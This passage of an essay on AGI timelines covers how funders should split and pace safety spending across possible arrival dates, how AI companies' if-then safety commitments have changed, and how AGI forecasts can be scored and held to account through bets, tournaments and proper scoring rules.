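The funder's split matches the raw probabilities if nobody else is working on the problem, and otherwise only by coincidence. The split is also very sensitive to the forecast. Raising the chance of AGI in 2030 from 10% to 30% raises the best amount to spend on that scenario from 5 to 100. Timelines therefore matter much more for deciding how to divide a budget than for deciding whether to have one.

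The last two rows add compounding, which could come from training people who will be working in 2040. Growth of 5% a year from 2026 to 2040 would double the work, and the best split would return to 20 for 2030. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Even at 10%, each researcher-year would become 3.8 by 2040, and the funder should spend almost nothing on 2030. But the movement may grow without the funder's help, so the growth the funder causes is probably smaller.

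### How fast to spend

A funder can also save money and decide later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. The funder buys research knowledge and trained people, as well as influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%.

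Spending has diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on research yields only 1.23 times as much research, and doubling spending on influence yields 1.15 times as much influence. Influence also loses half its value in about three years. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so the first preparation adds little, the next adds a lot, and further work adds little again.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
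|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

*Approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.*

The community was spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that it should spend faster. The bottom row shows that when safety is harder, the best plan can be to spend either faster or slower. If safety is hard and AGI is close, the funder must spend heavily to reach the steep part of the curve in time. If AGI is further away, it can be better to let the money grow first. In a few cases where AGI was expected around 2030, the best plan was to save for a late arrival, because no affordable amount of spending would have helped much before 2030.

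They also tried adding a reliable alarm that rings shortly before AGI, though no such alarm exists. Six months' notice improved the funder's prospects by 36%. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it rang, so expecting a warning isn't a reason for a funder to wait.

The model has about 40 inputs, which Cook estimated after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". It leaves out most research by people the funder doesn't pay, and it assumes that no spending can delay AGI. Its assumption about savings failed eighteen days after Cook and Corlouer published, when Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt. More than half of the wealth in the community's total had belonged to him.

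*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even when AGI was close. It qualifies that result with "If this model is correct. Which it's not," and says short timelines might still be a reason to spend faster. The two models agree on the direction but differ by up to seven times on the amount, so they are more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for setting a budget.

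The best date to plan for also depends on whether someone has money or skills to offer. Forethought compared how much good the same effort would do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concluded that experienced researchers and policymakers probably do most to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by preparing for early arrival, because they can start now. Funders probably do more by aiming up to ten years ahead, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train people.

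Forethought also guessed that a future without AI takeover would be 30% to 50% better if automation came by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought calls this a rough note and isn't very confident in it. These comparisons also leave out how likely each date is, so a reader has to multiply by that separately.

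### Hedging on early arrival and betting on it

In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging against early AGI, which means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AGI comes early. Betting on early AGI goes further and neglects the chance that it comes late. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early AGI, though he admits that it's hard to know everything they are doing.

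Ord gives examples of slow projects that succeeded. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. Now hundreds of people work in it and governments compete to hire them. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close.

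These examples are all successes, and Ord chose them, so they don't show how often slow projects work. His arithmetic is more persuasive. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, from planning it to people reading it. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On that estimate, a five-year project is the better choice if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as valuable as one that has its effect immediately.

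Ord concedes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work today. But he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. Work that prepares for late arrival should also depend less on today's companies and politicians. He points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, China may by then have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls.

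Effective Altruism Forum readers disagreed about the implications of the Forethought essay, which was reposted there. One accepted that timelines are uncertain but thought most people should still focus on early arrival, because a world like today's is easier to plan for and the danger is greater if AGI comes soon. This reader gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years.

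If that automation is the deadline, a five-year project has to be twice as good as an immediate one to be worth choosing, instead of 1.25 times as good. So Ord and this reader would choose differently only when the five-year project is between 1.25 and 2 times as good. Ord thinks people's best options are often several times better than their second best. If so, the two would usually agree about what a particular person should do.

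The same reader also thought that work for early arrival would remain useful if AGI came late, but that work for late arrival would be less useful if AGI came early. How much of the work for early arrival remains useful depends on how late AGI comes. Cook guessed in 2022 that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050. Research could lose much less of its value by 2035, and the people who did it would still have their skills. Critics of AI companies have a stronger objection, which is that a company racing to the front because it thinks AGI is close can bring AGI closer, and nobody can undo that if its forecast was wrong.

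Another reader doubted that the safety community hedges well even against early arrival. Many of its researchers work on alignment, making AI systems pursue what people intend. The sooner AGI comes, the less likely they are to finish, so this reader wanted more work on delaying it. Hardly any research on other problems, such as how to share power fairly, covers what people should do if that research isn't finished in time.

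A single funder or researcher doesn't have to prepare for every possible arrival date. In the example above, a funder who gave AGI in 2030 a 30% chance was right to spend everything on preparing for 2030, but only because others were doing 400 researcher-years of work for 2040. If everyone made the funder's choice, no one would be preparing for 2040.

### Measures for any date and measures for particular dates

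Sarma and colleagues identify some measures that are valuable whenever AGI arrives and others that make sense only on some timelines. Forethought gives several more examples of work that depends on when AGI arrives.

| Measure | When it is most useful |
|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI systems and track their progress | Any date |
| International forums for coordination | Any date |
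| Strict safety requirements in the near future | Early arrival |
| Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques | Early arrival |
| Recruiting school and university students | 2035 or later |
| Supporting candidates for junior political offices | 2035 or later |
| Building a strong AI safety community in China | 2035 or later |
| Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before responding | Late arrival |

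Funding only the measures that help whenever AGI arrives may be a mistake. A measure can be fairly useful on every date and still do less good than two specialised ones, one for early arrival and one for late. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for the two cases instead of a single strategy for both. In the table, government testing helps at any date, but it doesn't replace a plan for 2029 or a new generation of researchers for 2045.

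Sarma and colleagues say governments should fund AI research, computing infrastructure and training steadily, whatever they believe about timelines, because such programmes take years to mature and are costly to stop and restart. For measures that depend on when AGI arrives, they want governments to state the date they are assuming and when they will reconsider.

### Commitments to act when something happens

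People can agree on an observation that will trigger safety work, instead of starting now for an early arrival that may not happen. A trigger helps only if it comes early enough to finish the work in time. If a government waited until AI could complete software projects of several weeks on its own, which may happen in 2027, a safety standard that takes five years to develop wouldn't be ready until 2032. Triggers are therefore best for quick measures, and slow measures have to start based on a forecast.

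AI companies have used triggers in their safety policies, usually as *if-then commitments*. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

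The hard part is defining the "if" condition. Some laws use the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Inspectors can check this number in the developer's records, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. Anthropic's thresholds were based on capabilities, which are closer to the real concern but harder to check. By 2025 they included the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use weapons such as biological ones, and the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

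Anthropic acted on the weapons threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent. Treating doubt as if the model had crossed the threshold makes a vague threshold much more useful, because the company can't delay by asking for more proof. But eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by some of its own staff. A commitment doesn't fully bind a company that can weaken it just before it applies.

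Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company went further in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research and replacing the yes-or-no trigger with more flexible responses. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense for the company to bind only itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked well and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent.

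Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats Anthropic's policy change as a question of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI in 2016 and has since joined Anthropic, argued for the change. Karnofsky publicly promoted if-then commitments in 2024 but now thinks the specific ones were a mistake and prefers to set goals instead.

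Sarma and colleagues had a related doubt about "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would use thresholds to prompt a fresh assessment and give people a shared vocabulary, without promising a particular response.

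The exams are weak evidence against trip wires, because nobody had promised to act when AI passed them. Anthropic's record is a better test, though it is only one company. It kept the commitment that required paying for extra safeguards, but dropped the one that could have stopped its work while rivals continued. Companies are therefore more likely to keep triggers that start a review or a moderate expense than triggers that halt development, unless the halt also binds competitors. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

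Somebody also has to check whether AI has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company mostly did this itself, partly through an officer it appointed to the task. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for publishing risk reports and for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. It was the ninth version in less than three years and the fifth since February, and Anthropic had revised one of its capability thresholds in May. Regular revision is sensible while people are still learning what to measure, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept a promise or changed it.

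GovAI says that company policies like this one have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The two state laws include triggers that are much easier to judge, because they depend on something having already gone wrong. New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, and California already requires reports within 15 days. Companies still largely control the capability thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they write those frameworks themselves and can change them if they publish their reasons.

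## How can forecasters be held to account before the event?

Nobody can score a prediction of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes, and by then few people remember the exact wording. But anyone with a view about AGI in 2035 probably also has views about AI progress next year, which other people can check much sooner.

### What the old predictions show

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. The dates often differed by fifty years, and 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away.

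That range is comfortable for forecasters because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody is likely to prove them wrong during their current careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

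Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Some people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, noted that Grace could find it only because they had published their data.

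Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people outside AI and futurism. The samples are small, but the groups do seem to differ. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues still repeated the original finding in 2026, ten years after its authors withdrew it.

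Armstrong and Sotala also found that the predicted waits for AI followed a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed and in the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. For example, someone who said in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2050 couldn't have been among the failures.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor quality of the predictions holds up better. People become good at judgments when they quickly learn whether they were right, and most AI experts get no such feedback on their AGI dates. Armstrong and Sotala recommended breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions, which some forecasters had done but a surprising number hadn't.

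### "Right, but off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

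Tetlock also asked some of them in advance how much each possible outcome would change their minds, then went back to them afterwards. Those whose predictions had come true mostly became as confident as they had said they would, but those whose predictions had failed changed their minds much less than they had promised. They said that the conditions they had assumed hadn't held, an outside shock had intervened, the event had almost happened, or an unlikely outcome had occurred. Some said they had only got the timing wrong and the event would still happen.

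The excuse of being wrong only about the timing is the most tempting one for people who forecast AGI. Someone who predicted that a dictatorship would collapse within five years did understand something about it if it collapsed in the seventh. But when someone predicts "AGI by 2027" among people who all expect AGI eventually, only the date is in dispute, so a forecaster who gets the date wrong can't claim to have been right about anything the others doubted.

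Sceptics can also explain away a wrong forecast. If AGI arrives in 2029, someone who predicted 2050 can blame an unforeseeable breakthrough or deny that the machine is really AGI.

If AGI arrived in 2029, a forecaster who said 2027 would deserve more credit than one who said 2050. The fair way to give that credit is to have forecasters publish probabilities for several dates, so that their scores reflect the size of the error and they don't have to argue for credit afterwards.

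### How to score a probability

Forecasters can avoid a bad score by being vague. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of famous futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for accuracy. He couldn't grade John Naisbitt's predictions because they were too vague, and most of Gerard K. O'Neill's were too far in the future to grade.

Probabilities are much easier to grade. The most common method is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

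Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date, and another gives it 5%.

| Outcome | Score of the 60% forecaster | Score of the 5% forecaster | Which forecaster the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI doesn't arrive | 0.36 | 0.0025 | The 5% forecaster, by 2.4 to 1 |
| AGI arrives | 0.16 | 0.9025 | The 60% forecaster, by 12 to 1 |

If AGI doesn't arrive, the first forecaster's Brier score is 144 times as bad as the second's. But the first forecaster thought this outcome 40% likely and the second thought it 95% likely, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. The Brier score measures how far each forecast was from the outcome, not how strongly the outcome favours one forecaster over the other.

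Another method, the *logarithmic score*, comes closer to measuring the evidence. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If AGI doesn't arrive, the two forecasters score 0.92 and 0.05, a difference equal to the natural logarithm of 2.4.

Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes that the chance of an event is q and says that it is p. The Brier score they should expect is:

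q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Forecasters can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If we used the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it, someone who believed 60% would expect a score of 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%. Since lower scores are better, the rule would reward exaggeration.

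A proper scoring rule can deal with the excuse that a forecast was wrong only about timing. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and 80% by 2035, while another gives it 5% and 15%. If AGI arrives in 2032, their Brier scores for the two dates total 0.40 and 0.73. Lower is better, so the first forecaster does better despite having expected AGI too early. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the totals are 1.00 and 0.03.

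One question rarely gives much evidence about whose forecasts are better. If the same two people disagreed as strongly about ten unrelated events and none of them happened, the evidence would favour the second person by more than 5,000 to 1. This is the main reason to look for many smaller predictions that can be checked before AGI arrives.

### Reading a bet closely

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

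The bet is worth taking for Brundage only if the probability p he gives to AI doing eight tasks satisfies 2,000p > 20,000(1 − p), which means p is above about 91%. It is worth taking for Marcus at any lower probability. Someone who gave AI a 2% chance and someone who gave it an 80% chance would both be happy to take his side, so Marcus and Brundage rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

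Even the 91% is best treated as a public statement of confidence with some money attached, because both men promised to donate their own sum whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 in any case, and if he loses, he gives up only the choice of charity. His reputation is probably the larger stake.

They divide the tasks into three levels:

- Four are things they might expect of ordinary adults: follow an unseen film and know when to laugh, answer searching questions about a new novel, write accurate obituaries, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
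- Two need expert ability: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Since only six tasks are in the lower levels, Brundage can't win without at least two of the hardest four.

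The judges won't rule until after the deadline, but the public evidence suggests which tasks could go his way. Converting proofs looks closest. GPT-6 Astra formalised the proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, and proof-checking software has accepted Claude's result on invariant subspaces. But the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The autumn's mathematical results are also the best candidates for a Nobel-calibre discovery, if the judges count mathematics as science.

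Books and screenplays look much further off. If AI fails at both, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight of the other tasks, including writing obituaries and legal briefs with nothing made up. If those eight were independent, each would need a probability of almost 99% for him to have a 91% chance overall. They aren't independent, since a better model would help with all of them, but one persistent weakness could still be enough to prove him wrong.

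The terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet show how hard it is to write a fair test. They ask whether each task is feasible with around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of someone's work, even if nobody has tried it. This stops Marcus from winning merely because no company wanted to write obituaries, but the judges may have to guess whether an untried task was feasible. After publishing the rules, Marcus and Brundage also specified the length and quality of the obituaries and softened the proof task in response to concerns from the mathematician Daniel Litt. These changes were fair because they made them openly and long before the deadline, whereas changing the test in January 2028 would be unfair.

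Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they don't say what fewer would mean. Brundage could lose the bet even if AI could follow films and write briefs and code, because it couldn't win an Oscar, which hardly any human can do either. We would therefore learn much more about AGI from a Brundage win than from a Marcus win.

### Forecasts that came due

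Some earlier forecasts have already been resolved. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued at length about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, and struggled to find any near-term event on which they disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

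In July 2025 Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. That favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, which is modest evidence after four years of waiting. Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold medal would perhaps raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is also a 2 to 1 shift in the odds. Because he said this in advance, nobody had to argue in 2025 about how the result should change his views.

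Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet that was settled sooner. In April 2022, in response to the LessWrong user who had called for a short-timelines fire alarm and then withdrawn the call, they offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones, mostly benchmark scores, would occur before 2026. Barnett conceded in March 2023, around the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded by the end of that year. To their credit, both did so years before they had to. But the bet was mostly about benchmarks, and the user's original claim that extremely dangerous AI might be three to seven years away is still open.

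In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), about whether AI would do specific tasks by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about a 20% chance each. She scored the predictions in August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
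| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | Close | Make a film good enough for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a decent visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure | Not done |
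| Mathematics | Solve the olympiad's hardest problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her score is weaker evidence about her calibration, because five answers can't reliably distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. A forecaster whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least four out of five right, and one whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time has a 34% chance.

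The individual results are more useful than the totals. Claude beat one Pokémon game in about 50 hours, but no AI had planned a wedding. Cotra relied heavily on two AI models for scoring, and they disagreed about the party prediction. She had thought of the mathematics prediction as being about the mathematics itself, but several people told her that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. An independent judge would have been better, but would still have had to settle the same ambiguities.

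In the same January post, Planned Obsolescence also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance of an irrecoverable loss of control. If the year ends without that automation, the evidence will favor a forecast that it was impossible over this one by only 1.1 to 1. The post included such low probabilities partly because some people assume that anyone worried about AI must be predicting immediate doom.

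The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario early this year and found that measurable quantities had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. The self-assessment was unusually candid and gave critics a figure to use. It didn't test the scenario's most disputed prediction, that AI doing its own research would produce superintelligence within months.

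The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the longest-running public scorecard of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than", such as his prediction that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

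His scorecard also shows the danger of marking your own work. He predicted that a widely agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the neural-network method behind most modern AI, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that large language models qualified and marked himself right. Language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge would have left the question open or marked him wrong.

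Independent scorekeepers have problems too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 11 forecasts by September, and only one, an olympiad gold by 2025, had come true. But the people who run the ledger choose "the loudest public predictions about AI", which are mostly optimistic. Someone who quietly said in 2022 that nothing much would happen, and was badly wrong, will not appear in it. They also mark forecasts only as hits or misses, so a claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 gets the same mark as a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by then. The first claim was much closer to the truth, since Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's merged code by the middle of 2026.

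### Who decides that it happened?

The forecasting site Metaculus has tried to write objective rules for deciding whether AGI has arrived. Its best-known AGI question requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against expert interrogators, do well on a broad knowledge test, solve job-interview programming problems, and assemble a particular model car from its instructions.

Anyone can check whether a machine has built the car. But an AI could replace every office worker in the world and still be unable to build it, and the Metaculus question would stay open. A system might also meet all four conditions and be unable to hold down a job. So the Metaculus average is a forecast about those tests, though people often quote it as a forecast about AGI. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus are always catching people out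 over resolution criteria.

The Forecasting Research Institute will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panellists agree that a system meets the definition. This handles cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but forecasters must also predict what other forecasters will say. Many of the judges will have publicly expected AGI around 2050, so a panel might be slow to recognise it in 2032.

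Marcus and Brundage compromised by using written tasks and giving the judges wide discretion. This is probably the best of the three options for a concept as vague as AGI, as long as the two sides choose the judges before anyone knows the result.

### How experts and superforecasters did

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

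The forecasters did badly on AI. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's summary, compares the results with the probabilities each group had assigned to them.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
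| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each line the evidence favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but the true figure is much lower because the results aren't independent. All four depend on how fast language models improved. The experts still clearly beat the superforecasters on AI, and general forecasting skill didn't prevent the superforecasters from making a large error in an unfamiliar field.

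Superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, their median date for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Over the previous nine months, they had raised their estimate of AI's impact on society in the years to 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

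Both groups' forecasts may still be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them how long a task AI would be able to do 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. AI could do 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. AI had made most of the progress they expected for the year in under three weeks.

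An earlier forecast by the same panel also looks cautious now. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2040. AI met that standard in 2026, with the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. A Brier score of 0.16 for the 60% forecast would not reflect the important fact that this happened fourteen years before the deadline. The panellists mostly forecast far less than the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

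### Does a good short-run record carry over?

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate on near-term AI questions and see what they believe about other topics. It hopes to learn something from this, though the people who best predict next year's benchmarks may not be the best guides to AGI.

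Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill transfers so easily. Someone can be well calibrated on whether AI will pass 90% on a knowledge test by a given year, but badly calibrated on when it will reach human-level general intelligence. AI researchers lack practice at forecasting and superforecasters lack knowledge of the field, and no evidence shows which kind of expertise deserves more weight for AGI. Tetlock has a similar worry about his own method. He and his co-authors say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that tournaments fit these questions badly, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

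Forecasters have a much better record on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, where events mostly happened as often as the crowd expected. But forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased, and the longest forecasts ran for years, not decades.

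AI systems may soon have longer forecasting records than any person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the best models are now about level with superforecasters on short-run questions, and a model can answer thousands of these in a day. Alexander says nobody yet knows how much of this success will carry over to less traditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. A good record on short-run questions therefore may not show that an AI's forecast of AGI is reliable, and the same is true for a person's.

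A forecast of when AGI will arrive combines estimates of how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Short-run questions mainly test the estimate of speed, but consistent errors in that estimate still matter. Suppose someone expects AGI in 20 years and finds that AI keeps reaching milestones 40% faster than they predicted. If they have judged the distance correctly and the pace holds, their estimate should fall to about 14 years. Cotra declined to shorten her own forecasts mechanically because she had chosen tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. That is a good reason to shorten a forecast by less, but not to leave it unchanged.

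### Who gains from which forecast

The head of an AI company who says AGI is near attracts investors and staff, and safety organisations get attention and donations when danger seems close. Companies that want to avoid regulation benefit from the claim that AGI is not near, and critics of AI can build a career on scepticism. Marcus sells books about the failings of AI, and Barnett's company depends on AI continuing to develop.

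Judging forecasters by their motives is a poor substitute for checking their track records, because people with something to gain may also know more. In Todd's review, for example, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of the public, who had nothing to gain.

The penalties for error are more uneven than the rewards. Newspapers readily report when a predicted near date passes without AGI, but if AGI arrives, people will have more urgent concerns than which sceptics were wrong. A sceptic who wants to be accountable has to make predictions that could be proved wrong before AGI arrives, as Brooks has done.

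Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. The chip industry adopted it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A widely believed forecast of early AGI may attract enough investment to make it come true, or alarm governments into a slowdown that makes it false. It is hard to blame forecasters for either effect, but they should say in advance how they assume others will react.

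### What a testable forecast should contain

A public forecast of AGI needs a definition, someone to judge it, and probabilities for more than one date. It also needs at least one earlier prediction on which people with other timelines would disagree, and a statement of how the result would change the forecaster's mind. Here is one that an imaginary sceptic could publish today:

> I think there is an 8% chance that, by the end of 2030, any company will be able to buy an AI system that does 90% of the tasks in every office occupation as well as an experienced employee, at no more than five times the cost. I put the chance by the end of 2040 at 35%. Three judges, chosen jointly by me and someone who thinks I'm wrong, will decide by majority whether this has happened. I also give a 20% chance that an AI will run a shop at a profit for a full year, without human managers, before the end of 2028.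 I will raise my 8% to 20% if that happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These forecasts assume that no government stops the training of new models for more than six months. I will publish an update every January and leave the old versions online.

The numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could use the same wording but give the shop a 60% chance, compared with the sceptic's 20%. If an AI makes the shop profitable, the evidence will favour their forecast over the sceptic's by 3 to 1, and if none does, it will favour the sceptic's by 2 to 1. Both forecasters would know the result by January 2029.
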